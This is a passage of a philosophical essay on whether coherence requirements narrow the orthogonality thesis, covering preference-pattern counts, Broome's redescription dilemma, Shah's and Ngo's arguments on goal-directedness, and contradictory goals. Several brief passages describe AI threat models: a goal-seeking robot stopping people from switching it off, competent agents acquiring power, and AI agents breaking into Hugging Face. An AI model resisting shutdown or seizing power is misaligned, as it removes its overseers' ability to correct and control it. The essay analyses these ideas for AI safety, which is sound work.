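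Capping the value of the paperclips solves this. The machine could get 1 point if it never kills anyone, plus n/(n + 1,000,000) points for making n paperclips. Any number of paperclips is then worth less than 1 point, so the machine never accepts a certain killing in exchange for paperclips. It ranks every sure outcome as the original goal did, and only its attitude to risk has changed. But a 1 percent chance of killing someone lowers its expected score by only 0.01 points, so a machine with no paperclips will run that risk for about 10,100 of them. Raising the reward for not killing to a million points lowers the risk it will accept to less than one in a million, but no finite reward lowers it to zero.

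If we define a goal's content as the state of the world it aims at, the machine has kept its goal, since it still aims at a world with many paperclips and nobody killed. Anyone who meant "never kill, whatever the odds" will disagree, because they considered the refusal to gamble with lives part of the goal.

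## How much does the requirement remove, and how should that be counted?

Requiring coherence excludes nearly all preference patterns, but it excludes none of the things a goal can be about. Whether it greatly shrinks the range of goals therefore depends on which of these we count.

### Counting preference patterns

*On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) starts with one judge who compares three objects two at a time and always prefers one of the two. Each of the three comparisons can go either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Six are rankings, with one object preferred to both others and a second preferred to the third. In the other two, the preferences run in a circle, in one direction or the other.

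With three options, six of the eight patterns meet the requirement, but the share falls quickly as options are added. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and so 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Tournament* gives the same formula for the number of possible results of a competition in which n players all meet once and no match is a draw. The transitive patterns are the rankings, and there are n! of them, because there are n choices for first place, n − 1 for second, and so on.

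| Options | Patterns | Transitive patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

The fall is steep because any circle of strict preferences, however long, contains a circle of three options, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) point out in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*. A coherent pattern can't have any circular triples, but a pattern over ten options has 30 on average, because ten options form 120 triples and a quarter of the possible patterns for each triple are circular.

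The transitive share is smaller if the agent can also be indifferent between options. With three options, 13 of the 27 possible preference patterns are transitive, and with five, 541 of 59,049 are. These figures don't cover preferences among gambles, where continuity and independence would exclude more patterns.

### Counting what goals are about

The rankings can be grouped by the option that comes first. If an agent's goal is to bring about option A, a coherent version of the goal needs a ranking with A at the top, but the other options can go in any order. With ten options, there are 9! = 362,880 such rankings. In general, each of the n options comes first in (n − 1)! rankings, so the coherence requirement doesn't rule out any option as the favourite.

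The two counts are compatible because the remaining rankings are spread evenly over the possible favourites. Many of the discarded patterns also had a favourite. Of the 35 trillion patterns over ten options, about 2 percent contain an option that the agent prefers to every other, but only about one in 190,000 of those is a full ranking. For example, an agent might want paperclips above all but have circular preferences among nine kinds of scrap metal. Making its preferences about scrap consistent would not change its main goal. The other 98 percent of patterns have no favourite to preserve.

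The count by content is the relevant one for the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* requires only that, for any goal system, some possible algorithm of extremely high intelligence has it. He also treats every goal as equivalent to maximizing a utility function, so his count excludes circular patterns from the start. Yudkowsky's version on Arbital likewise requires "at least one possible agent" for each goal. One ranking per favourite would be enough for this, and coherence leaves (n − 1)! rankings for each. Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that a friendly agent and a paperclip maximizer should still exist, and the same could be said of an agent with any other favourite among the options.

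The coherence requirement is a bigger problem for some statements of the thesis. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes a version in which the space of possible minds contains agents with "almost any set of preferences". If a set of preferences means a preference pattern, this version is incompatible with requiring coherence, because with ten options the requirement would exclude all but one set in ten million.

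One might suspect that the count by content is rigged, since it counts favourites and every strict ranking of finitely many options has one. Perhaps some circular patterns express an aim that no ranking can. Nurmi (2014), in *Are We Done with Preference Rankings?*, offers a candidate. Someone compares three universities, x, y and z, on research, teaching and outside impact, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the criteria rank them as follows:

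- research: x, y, z
- teaching: y, z, x
- impact: z, x, y

The person then prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each time by two criteria to one. Nurmi argues that such preferences can be rational because the person has good reasons for them.

If he is right, coherence excludes the sensible practice of preferring, in every comparison, the university that is better on most of the criteria. But that practice is a method of comparing universities, not a state of the world to aim at, and in this case no university beats both of the others. An agent that added up each university's scores on all three criteria would care about the same qualities without having circular preferences. So the example is a good reason to doubt that rationality requires transitivity, but a much weaker reason to think that the coherence requirement removes a goal from the thesis's scope.

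### Three ways to break a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing any one of the three comparisons turns the circle into a ranking:

| New preference | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A over C | A, B, C |
| B over A | B, C, A |
| C over B | C, A, B |

Each repair reverses one of the agent's three preferences, keeps the other two, and puts a different option first. The other three rankings all need two reversals. The three options occupy equivalent positions in the circle, so the preferences alone give no reason to choose one single reversal over another. The agent could also become indifferent among all three options, which treats them alike but gives up every preference it had.

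The goals discussed earlier also had several coherent versions, but those versions mostly had the same best outcomes and differed over risk or trade-offs. The coherent versions of a circular pattern differ in what the agent wants most. If A is a world full of paperclips and B a world of flourishing people, one repair produces a paperclip maximizer and another a friendly agent, so it makes no sense to speak of *the* coherent version.

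Psychologists and voting theorists know this problem well. In 1961, Slater proposed measuring how inconsistent a person's choices are by finding the ranking that reverses the fewest of them. The three-way tie above is the smallest case where his rule gives no single answer, and larger patterns can produce stranger ties. Nurmi describes one with seven options, A to G, and hence 21 comparisons. Two rankings are equally close to it, each reversing four comparisons:

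- B, A, C, D, E, F, G
- A, C, D, E, F, G, B

The first has B as the best option and the second has it as the worst.

More information can sometimes break a tie. Maas and colleagues ask a judge each question several times and give more weight to the steadier answers. If the judge chooses A over B and B over C every time, but C over A only two times out of three, their method reverses the last preference and returns A, B, C. If all three answers are perfectly steady, the method stops, and they recommend reconsidering the data or the assumption that people's true preferences are never circular. The method can therefore remove a circle caused by random error, but it doesn't choose a repair for an agent whose preferences really are circular.

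Kemeny's rule applies the same idea to several rankings at once, such as the three criteria for universities. It finds the ranking that disagrees with them on the fewest pairs in total. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains that this is equivalent to weighting each majority preference by its margin and reversing the set with the smallest total weight that removes every circle. In Nurmi's example all the margins are equal, so the rule ends in the same three-way tie. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, cites a classical result that no circle can occur when more than two thirds of the criteria agree on every pair, but in the universities example exactly two thirds agree on each pair.

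Even when there is a single closest ranking, finding it can be very hard. Peters and Madarasi independently proved in July 2026 that the problem is NP-complete for just three rankings, so no known method is fast on every large case. Peters's proof, which settled a question open for 25 years, relies on a reduction found by GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. Madarasi also proved a similar hardness result for checking whether a proposed ranking is the unique best one. An agent with many conflicting preferences might therefore be unable to work out which coherent agent it most resembles. This casts some doubt on the expectation that such agents will make themselves coherent in a predictable way, but it doesn't weaken the orthogonality thesis, because a designer can start from a ranking.

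### "Most goals" needs a measure

The figure of one in ten million comes from weighting every pattern equally, as if the agent had settled each comparison by tossing a fair coin. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya say this assumption is often unrealistic, because the things being compared usually differ in quality. In one model they discuss, each comparison has a fixed probability of agreeing with a hidden ranking. If that probability is 90 percent, a pattern over ten options has about a 2.5 percent chance of being transitive. At 99 percent, the chance is about 70 percent. All three calculations cover the same 35 trillion possible patterns and differ only in the weights.

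With infinitely many possible goals, even weighting them equally stops making sense, because the proportion that are coherent can depend on the order of the list. The same is true of whole numbers. In their familiar order, half are even. The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, and so on also contains every positive whole number exactly once, but it puts two odd numbers before each even one, so in the long run only a third of its entries are even. Goals have no familiar order, and someone listing them could put two incoherent ones before each coherent one, or the reverse.

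*Counting arguments in AI safety* makes a similar point about AI goals using Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random radius and draws the chord at right angles to it through a random point on it, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it, and the same is true of "a random goal".

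A commenter on the essay objects that some measures are still better than others, and suggests writing goals as strings of bits and giving shorter strings more weight. The author replies that there is probably no single privileged way to encode a goal. With the ten options, the choice of encoding can make a large difference. Listing an answer for each of the 45 pairs takes 45 bits, but 22 bits are enough to specify a ranking. If each extra bit halves a string's weight, rankings get nearly half of the total weight in a language that allows both kinds of description, but only one ten-millionth in a language that allows only the 45-bit lists.

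The count by favourites depends less on these choices, because every option survives as a possible favourite on any measure. This suits a thesis about what is possible, but treating a count as a forecast is a mistake. If the number of possible minds of each kind were a guide to which minds to expect, we should expect circular preferences, which outnumber rankings ten million to one with only ten options.

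Gyges compares forecasts of this kind to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen by chance. That argument fails because evolution doesn't draw proteins at random. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy, however many useless proteins there are. Gyges thinks predictions of certain doom from AI rest on the same mistake. That may be unfair to some who make them, but one passage Gyges quotes does warn about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function".

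A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* offers a better version of the argument: friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space under almost any measure, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The author replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet natural selection readily produced legged animals. Someone who knew only that fraction would have wrongly predicted that legs were very unlikely to evolve. The author grants that counts are some evidence about what AI systems will want, but thinks they deserve less weight the further they are from how those systems are actually trained.

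## Does coherence exclude anything once outcomes can be redescribed?

The counts in the previous section were based on a fixed list of options. But an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences only if the A it chooses over B is the same thing as the A it rejects for C. If the agent regards them as two different things, its preferences are not circular, even though none of them has changed. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that unless something limits how outcomes can be redescribed, a coherence requirement rules out nothing. AI safety researchers have since had much the same argument about machines.

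### Maurice and the mountains

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) sets out Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. He doesn't have the same worry about choosing Rome over mountaineering, because he can put that choice down to being cultured.

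His preferences run in a circle, yet he has a sensible reason for each of them. The usual way to defend him is to split "home" into two outcomes, according to what he turned down. He then has a ranking:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

All three of his choices follow from this ranking, and it contains no circle.

Sometimes a redescription like this is clearly correct. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you politely take the small one, so your preferences form a cycle. These choices aren't irrational, because taking the big apple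 and leaving your friend the small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving her the orange. A description that treats the two outcomes as the same omits something you care about.

Filipović's investor, Herb, is harder to defend than Maurice. He is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and wants only a high return. But he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when he could buy Renault, while Fiat seems a fine choice when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Treating "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" as different outcomes removes the circle, as the same move did for Maurice, even though Herb's preferences seem confused.

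### Why splitting always works

The method doesn't depend on the agent having a reason. Describe every outcome by both what the agent takes and what it turns down, and Maurice's three options become six outcomes:

| Choice | What he takes | What he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | home instead of Rome | Rome instead of home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome instead of mountaineering | mountaineering instead of Rome |
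| Mountaineering or home | mountaineering instead of home | home instead of mountaineering |

Each of the six outcomes appears in only one row, so we can give every outcome he takes a utility of 1 and every outcome he rejects 0 without contradiction. If an agent is indifferent between two options, both can get 1/2. Ranking gambles by their expected utility then satisfies all four axioms, as it does with any utility function.

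This redescription works for any number of options. With ten, there are 45 pairs to choose between and 90 finely described outcomes, two for each pair. Only about one in ten million of the preference patterns over ten options is transitive, but after redescription all 35 trillion patterns are. If the agent chooses from more than two options at a time, the description only needs to list every option it turned down.

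Redescribing outcomes can also make choices that violate independence consistent with expected utility. In the Allais case from the first section, no utilities fit both of the popular choices if "nothing" is a single outcome. But suppose that drawing the blank ticket is worse for someone who gave up a sure $2,400 to draw it. Let $2,500 have utility 1, $2,400 have 0.95, nothing have 0, and nothing after giving up a sure $2,400 have −1. The sure $2,400 then has an expected utility of 0.95, and the gamble people reject for it (33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one blank) has 0.947. In the other choice, the popular 33 tickets for $2,500 have an expected utility of 0.33, and the 34 for $2,400 have 0.323. Both popular choices therefore maximize expected utility.

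The redescribed Maurice must take on a new preference between the two versions of at least one option. If he ranked the two versions of home equally, and likewise those of Rome and mountaineering, the labels would make no difference and his preferences would be circular again. In the ranking above, he prefers staying at home having turned down Rome to staying at home having turned down the mountains. Nobody could ever offer him that choice, so the preference isn't "practical", Broome's term for preferences about choices a person could really face.

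### Broome's dilemma

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome criticizes the moderate Humean view of rationality. He uses "Humean" for someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even Hume's example of preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. An extreme Humean puts no limits on preferences, while a moderate Humean holds that some combinations, such as circular ones, are irrational. The claim that an intelligent agent could have any final goal, provided its goals are coherent, has a similar structure, but it concerns which agents are possible rather than which are rational.

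If agents may distinguish outcomes however they like, transitivity permits every pattern of practical preferences. Mamou describes two rules that Broome would use to prevent this. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people draw any distinctions they want, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Broome regards the two rules as essentially equivalent. Under either rule, Herb counts as irrational, assuming that the availability of Volkswagen shares is no reason to like Fiat shares less. Whether Maurice is irrational depends on whether staying at home really would be cowardly.

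A moderate Humean can't adopt either rule. Herb's preference for Fiat-instead-of-Renault over Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen is consistent with his other preferences, so calling it irrational means faulting a single preference for its content. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either give up moderation and let people choose in any pattern, or give up Humeanism.

Broome gives up Humeanism, so he needs a way to tell which differences between outcomes justify a preference. Filipović raises a problem for this with another version of the Maurice example. Maurice expects that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one, so he goes mountaineering. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we would have to know whether Maurice can rationally care about feeling silly, which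 is what the rule was supposed to settle. If his feeling does count, it is hard to explain why Herb's dislike of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen shouldn't.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have their own reason to avoid Broome's solution. Parfit's hedonist ignores any pain that falls on a future Tuesday. The day of the week seems a clear example of a difference that gives no reason for a preference, so a rule like Broome's would presumably rule out his preferences. Bostrom used this man to illustrate how strange a brilliant planner's goals could be. Including Broome's rule in the definition of "coherent" would therefore exclude Bostrom's own example, along with an unknown number of other goals that seem pointless to us.

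### Letting the agent's own concerns decide

James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean in 1996. In a passage Mamou quotes, Dreier would ask Maurice whether Maurice prefers the mountains to home because he cares about how that choice relates to the alternative of staying at home. If so, Maurice should also say that he would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, if that choice were possible. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational after all. A moderate Humean can accept this test because it requires only that Maurice's attitudes to imaginary choices fit his attitudes to real ones, and doesn't forbid any preference on its own.

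Mamou raises two objections to Dreier's test, each using an invented character. The first, Mauricette, makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. She prefers mountaineering to home however one describes home, so she fails the test, though her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. The second, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering. She passes the test, but that preference doesn't drive her choices.

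Dreier can answer the Mauricette case by allowing her to split Rome where Maurice split home. Her ranking, from best to worst, is then Rome instead of mountaineering, mountaineering, home, and Rome instead of home. Mamou anticipates this reply and objects that people would have to check far too many imaginary comparisons. Ten options would produce 90 finely described outcomes, with 3,960 imaginary comparisons among them and only 45 real ones. It would be unreasonable to require anyone to check them all, but people's preferences can be consistent even if they haven't checked them. The Alanis case shows that passing the consistency test doesn't explain why someone chooses as she does. A moderate Humean can grant this, because she claims only that preferences should be consistent, and Alanis's are.

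Herb is a bigger problem for Dreier, because he passes Dreier's test if he sincerely has the feelings he reports. Dreier also accepts that behaviour alone could never reveal intransitive preferences, since the alternatives a person faces on two occasions always differ in some respect. With his test, we can distinguish a Maurice who minds being a coward from one who simply chooses in circles, but only by asking them. The constraint therefore excludes some agents, but a coherent agent could still make any pattern of choices.

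In 1991, Philip Pettit approached the problem by asking what makes people want things. According to Mamou, Pettit holds that the properties of options motivate us, rather than the options themselves. John wants to go to the movies tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, so the same option both attracts and repels him. Decision theory starts from attitudes to options and has no account of when two options are the same. Pettit concludes that it must take one from everyday psychology. Mamou finds this conclusion unsupported and points out that Pettit never discusses whether a Humean can be moderate. Still, properties seem a natural way to decide whether "home" is one outcome or two for Maurice, since it is two if cowardice matters to him. But they don't limit what might matter to somebody, which could include the property "bought instead of Volkswagen".

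Mamou's own answer is that decision theory was never meant to judge descriptions. Leonard Savage, one of its founders, asked for a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. For someone who cares about tiramisu and is deciding whether to go to an Italian restaurant, the description has to include whether the restaurant serves it. The axioms apply only when the description contains everything the agent cares about. On this view, saying that Maurice had three options misdescribes his situation, and we can point this out without calling any preference irrational. Mamou would leave the question of which descriptions are right to a separate theory that has yet to be developed.

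Filipović doubts that any such theory will succeed, because he thinks every limit on redescription makes the requirements of rationality either too permissive or arbitrary. He suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity holds only in some domains. That would be awkward for the orthogonality thesis, which is about more or less any goal, because its defenders would have to say which goals belong to the domains where transitivity holds.

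Dreier, Pettit and Mamou all let the agent's own concerns determine what counts as a different outcome, which gives us a usable constraint once we know the agent's goal. Herb wants only a high return, and the return on a Fiat share doesn't depend on which other share he turned down. So his own goal requires him to treat the two Fiat outcomes alike, without any theory of what is worth wanting. Similarly, a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips can't justify circular preferences among three factories by distinguishing "factory A instead of B" from "factory A instead of C" if A makes the same number of paperclips either way.

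Coherence now excludes a bad way of pursuing a goal rather than the goal itself. The machine with circular preferences among factories is failing to maximize paperclips, and it would be natural to treat this as a defect in its intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, without narrowing the range of possible goals. Another machine might care about which factory it had turned down as an end in itself, which would be a bizarre final goal, but the orthogonality thesis is supposed to allow for those.

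### A robot that only twitches

Yudkowsky has argued that a sufficiently optimized agent will look coherent to us, because it will already have removed any inconsistency a human could predict. Some readers took this to mean that a very intelligent machine must be pursuing goals. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied that this doesn't follow, since *any* behaviour maximizes some utility function.

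An agent's policy specifies what it would do after every possible history of the world. We can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 point each time it does what its policy specifies and 0 points each time it does anything else. No behaviour scores higher than the agent's own, so the agent maximizes this function. Shah applies this construction to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent whose policy was generated at random.

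The scoring needs a small repair if the world can end. Suppose that under the policy, the agent should switch itself off at the second step. An agent that obeys gets 2 points. An agent that disobeys loses a point at that step, but can then earn a point at every later step by following the policy in its new situation. A commenter who had worked on an earlier version of the construction pointed out that the agent should score 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy. Shah agreed and explained that he had been assuming the world never ends.

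Shah's construction takes Maurice's trick to its limit. Each choice follows a different history, so no outcome appears in two choices, and none of the agent's choices can conflict. Dreier had made basically the same point with a similar construction more than twenty years earlier, as a commenter on Shah's post notes. Broome's account of the moderate Humean contains a related loophole. Moderate Humeans think it irrational to prefer act B to act A when you prefer A's result, but only if you have no intrinsic preference between the acts. Shah's utility function consists entirely of preferences about acts, so it falls under that exception.

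The robot in Shah's example just twitches, without trying to. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply and to stop people from turning it off, and Shah agrees that it could be dangerous. If the robot in his example breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigns the highest utility to breaking down at that moment. Shah claims only that the coherence theorems don't let us infer goals from intelligence. He doesn't deny that people will build machines with goals. He thinks that a machine with an explicit utility function written into it would usually behave as though it had a goal, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

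*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) grants that Shah's argument is sound but suggests that it overlooks a better question, which is whether treating a system as a utility maximizer is the best way to predict it. A one-line program that repeatedly prints "twitch" can predict the robot. A program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every movement and picked the one with the highest utility would be far longer and no more accurate. But it is much easier to predict a chess program's moves by asking what you would do to win than by working through its code by hand. By this standard, the chess program seems to have a goal and the robot doesn't.

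That would give us a reason to prefer coarse descriptions of outcomes, because a utility function that just lists everything an agent does is useless for prediction. But how useful a description is depends on who is predicting. Shah answered in the comments that many people without technical training understand their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want something, yet they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. He also saw no real conflict with his post, since he had wanted people to base arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization. And the fact that a model of agents is convenient doesn't rule out agents that don't fit it.

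### Would training remove the strange preferences?

The dispute revived in 2026, when a commenter under Shah's post complained that it misses how the argument for coherence works. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the score depends on later outcomes, circular strategies, such as paying a penny for each swap from apples to bananas to cherries and back to apples, will do badly, and training will remove them. Evolution did the same with animals, which is why they mostly act as if they had ranked their options. In theory an agent could have an infinite preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that too. The commenter cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arguing that AI agents with arbitrary preferences about histories would have been too incoherent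 to carry it out.

The replier divides the argument for AI risk into the claim that the agent cares about outcomes and the claim that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do frightening things, such as acquiring power, because these help with almost any aim. The replier takes Shah's point to be that both claims are needed. An agent could want to avoid all planning and act at random, and it could satisfy this desire very competently without frightening anyone. Training that grades outcomes is a good reason to think that future systems will care about outcomes, but it is a further premise about how people make them. The replier strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but no theorem guarantees this, and the replier thinks the possibility of exceptions matters for making such systems safe.

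The two commenters hardly disagree about what today's training methods will produce. The reply seems right on the logic. The preferences over histories also don't have to be as extreme as the complaint implies. The agent will keep trading in circles as long as it values each round at more than three pennies, so its preference doesn't have to be infinite. Training would still remove this preference, but only if the lost pennies lowered the agent's score.

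None of this narrows the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what kinds of agent are possible. Training affects which possible agents people end up with. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments do give a reason to expect goal-directed AI, but this doesn't narrow the thesis either. An agent that no sensible training process would produce is still possible, and it is coherent if we describe outcomes as whole histories.

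### Snapshots and histories

If defining outcomes as whole histories is too permissive, we can instead define them as snapshots of the world at a single moment. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) compares the two definitions using a version of the taxi-ride example. An agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to continue to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are histories, the agent evidently likes histories in which it travels in a circle. If they are snapshots, it has spent $150 to get back to where it started, which is incoherent if it could have stayed there.

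But it isn't quite back where it was. It is slightly older, it may be sunburned, and it remembers the trip. An agent that cared enough about any of these things would have had a good reason to go. To convict it of incoherence, we have to ignore such differences and classify snapshots by the features that people consider important. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem tells us to do this, or even tells us to use snapshots in the first place. Shah agrees that the axioms become more interesting if outcomes are snapshots, but sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would be about those. (Ngo later added that he was no longer sure his definitions of the two standards were useful, though he stood by the broad thrust.)

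Limiting goals to snapshots also excludes goals that people really have. One of Ngo's examples is wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. Any given snapshot might not show whether this happened, because the records of earlier readers may have vanished. If an agent with this goal must choose between a guaranteed 999 years with a reader and an even chance of a reader in all thousand years or in none, it takes the gamble, since 999 years is a failure. An agent that gives each snapshot a fixed value and adds up the values over time can't prefer the gamble regardless of which year would be missing. Each year's reader would have to be worth more than half of what all thousand are worth together, which is impossible.

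A similar problem affects the rule "never lie". The coherent versions worked because an outcome could include the fact that the agent had lied, even if the lie left no trace. Ngo thinks that people who judge acts by duties or character, as almost everyone sometimes does, are better described as caring about histories than about snapshots. If he is right, a coherence requirement that uses snapshots to exclude the circular traveller will also exclude much of ordinary morality.

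This is a problem for Yudkowsky's reply to Geraschenko. If outcomes are histories, the paperclip maximizer and the friendly agent both meet the coherence requirement, but so does every other pattern of behaviour, including going round in circles. The requirement then leaves the orthogonality thesis intact because it excludes nothing. If outcomes are snapshots, it does exclude some behaviour. A paperclip maximizer still meets it, since the paperclips in a snapshot can be counted. A friendly agent may not, if being friendly involves caring whether people kept their promises, told the truth or got what they deserved. A defender could choose a description in between, fine enough to include promises but too coarse to make travelling in circles coherent. But the axioms don't pick out that description, so the defender would need some other argument for it, and what the requirement excluded would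 depend on that argument.

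## Does coherence rule out a goal that contradicts itself?

An agent that prefers A to B and also prefers B to A has no utility function, so a coherence requirement excludes it. A contradiction can also lie inside a single goal. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A coherence requirement does not exclude this goal, but an agent with only this goal pursues nothing, because no number is both even and odd.

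### Apples that are both even and odd

The obvious utility function for the goal of making the number of apples both even and odd assigns 1 to a world that meets the goal and 0 to a world that doesn't. No possible world meets it, so every world gets 0 and the agent is indifferent between any two outcomes.

An agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete, because being indifferent between two options is a way of comparing them. They are transitive, because every option is at least as good as every other. Continuity applies only when an agent ranks three options from best to worst, which this agent never does. Independence holds because every mixture of options has an expected utility of 0. A money pump might take everything the agent owns, but the agent wouldn't regard that as a loss.

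Such an agent would also have no reason to count the apples, or to stop someone from switching it off, because no action would serve its goal better than doing nothing. It could still be very good at prediction and planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense, but its goal would never give it a reason to use these skills.

Yudkowsky's other hopeless goal, about a hash of the universe's quantum state, fails because nobody knows how to reach the possible worlds that score higher on it. With the apple goal, every plan gets the highest available score, so there is no better plan to look for.

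The constant function also doesn't distinguish between contradictory goals. Someone who wants a square circle and someone who wants a married bachelor get the same utility function as the person with the apples. So although this function ranks worlds exactly as each goal does, it seems a stretch to call it a coherent version of any of them.

We could try to rescue the goal by scoring its two halves separately:

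utility = a × (1 if the number is even, otherwise 0) + b × (1 if the number is odd, otherwise 0)

The number of apples in a world is either even or odd, so each world gets either a points or b points. If a and b are both 0.5, every world gets 0.5 and the agent is indifferent again. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the agent wants an even number of apples, and if it finds seven it will take one away. That goal is achievable, but it isn't the original one. The agent that wanted paperclips and staples still wanted both with any weights between 0 and 1, but no weights produce an agent that aims for a number that is both even and odd.

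So far only whole worlds have had scores. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, from his book *The Logic of Decision*, also scores propositions, so we can ask what score the goal itself would get. As Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains, Jeffrey takes the desirability of a proposition to be an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true, the rule is:

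Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A given A or B) + Des(B) × P(B given A or B)

Suppose a hungry person knows that if the number of apples is even, it is either two or four. Two apples are worth 10 to her and four are worth 20, and two is three times as likely as four. So the news that the number is even has a desirability of 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 20 = 12.5.

The same calculation for "the number is both even and odd" has nothing to average, because there is no way for this to be true. Its probability is zero, so working out the weights would mean dividing zero by zero. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which uses Jeffrey's theory to model agents whose values become more refined, therefore introduces a separate set of propositions that leaves out the contradiction. So in Jeffrey's theory, the impossible apples have no place in the agent's ranking, not even at the bottom.

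### Can a desire contradict anything?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have denied any contradiction here. He held that a belief is a kind of copy of the thing it is about, and that it contradicts truth when the two disagree. A passion, his word for a desire or an emotion, isn't a copy of anything. When he is angry, he writes, he is no more referring to some other object than when he is thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. A passion therefore can't contradict truth or reason.

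Desires seem to represent something. Wanting an even number of apples is different from wanting an odd number, and the difference is in what each desire is about. If desires represented nothing, wanting the number of apples to be both even and odd could not involve a contradiction, just as being tall cannot.

On the usual modern view, a desire has a proposition as its content, just as a belief does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it to be. On this view, the desire about the apples does have contradictory content, because the world can't come to be the way the person wants.

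Much of Hume's conclusion still holds after the change. Someone who believes that the number of apples is both even and odd is mistaken about the apples, but someone who merely wishes it were both is not, because wishing for something doesn't involve claiming that it is true.

*The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (Fink 2023) lists contradictory intentions, contradictory beliefs and circular preferences among the combinations that philosophers commonly regard as irrational. A final goal is supposed to guide action, so it is more like an intention than an idle wish. Even so, a moderate Humean doesn't have to call the apple goal irrational, because moderate Humeans judge preferences by how they fit together, and a constant utility function involves no preference for one thing over another.

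### Two wants that conflict

People much more often have two wants that can't both be satisfied than a single want that can't be. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, compares such conflicts with conflicts between beliefs. A man might believe that a certain person became a minister in October 1964, and also that this person was a Conservative. The two beliefs are logically consistent, but no minister who took office that month was a Conservative. Similarly, a thirsty but lazy man wants a drink and also wants to stay in his chair, but the drinks are in another room. Williams writes that "it is the world, not logic" that prevents him from having both, since he would have both if someone brought him a drink.

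A utility function can represent the lazy man. It might assign 2 points to having a drink and 1 to staying in his chair. The best outcome gives him both, and when he can't have both, he gets up to get the drink.

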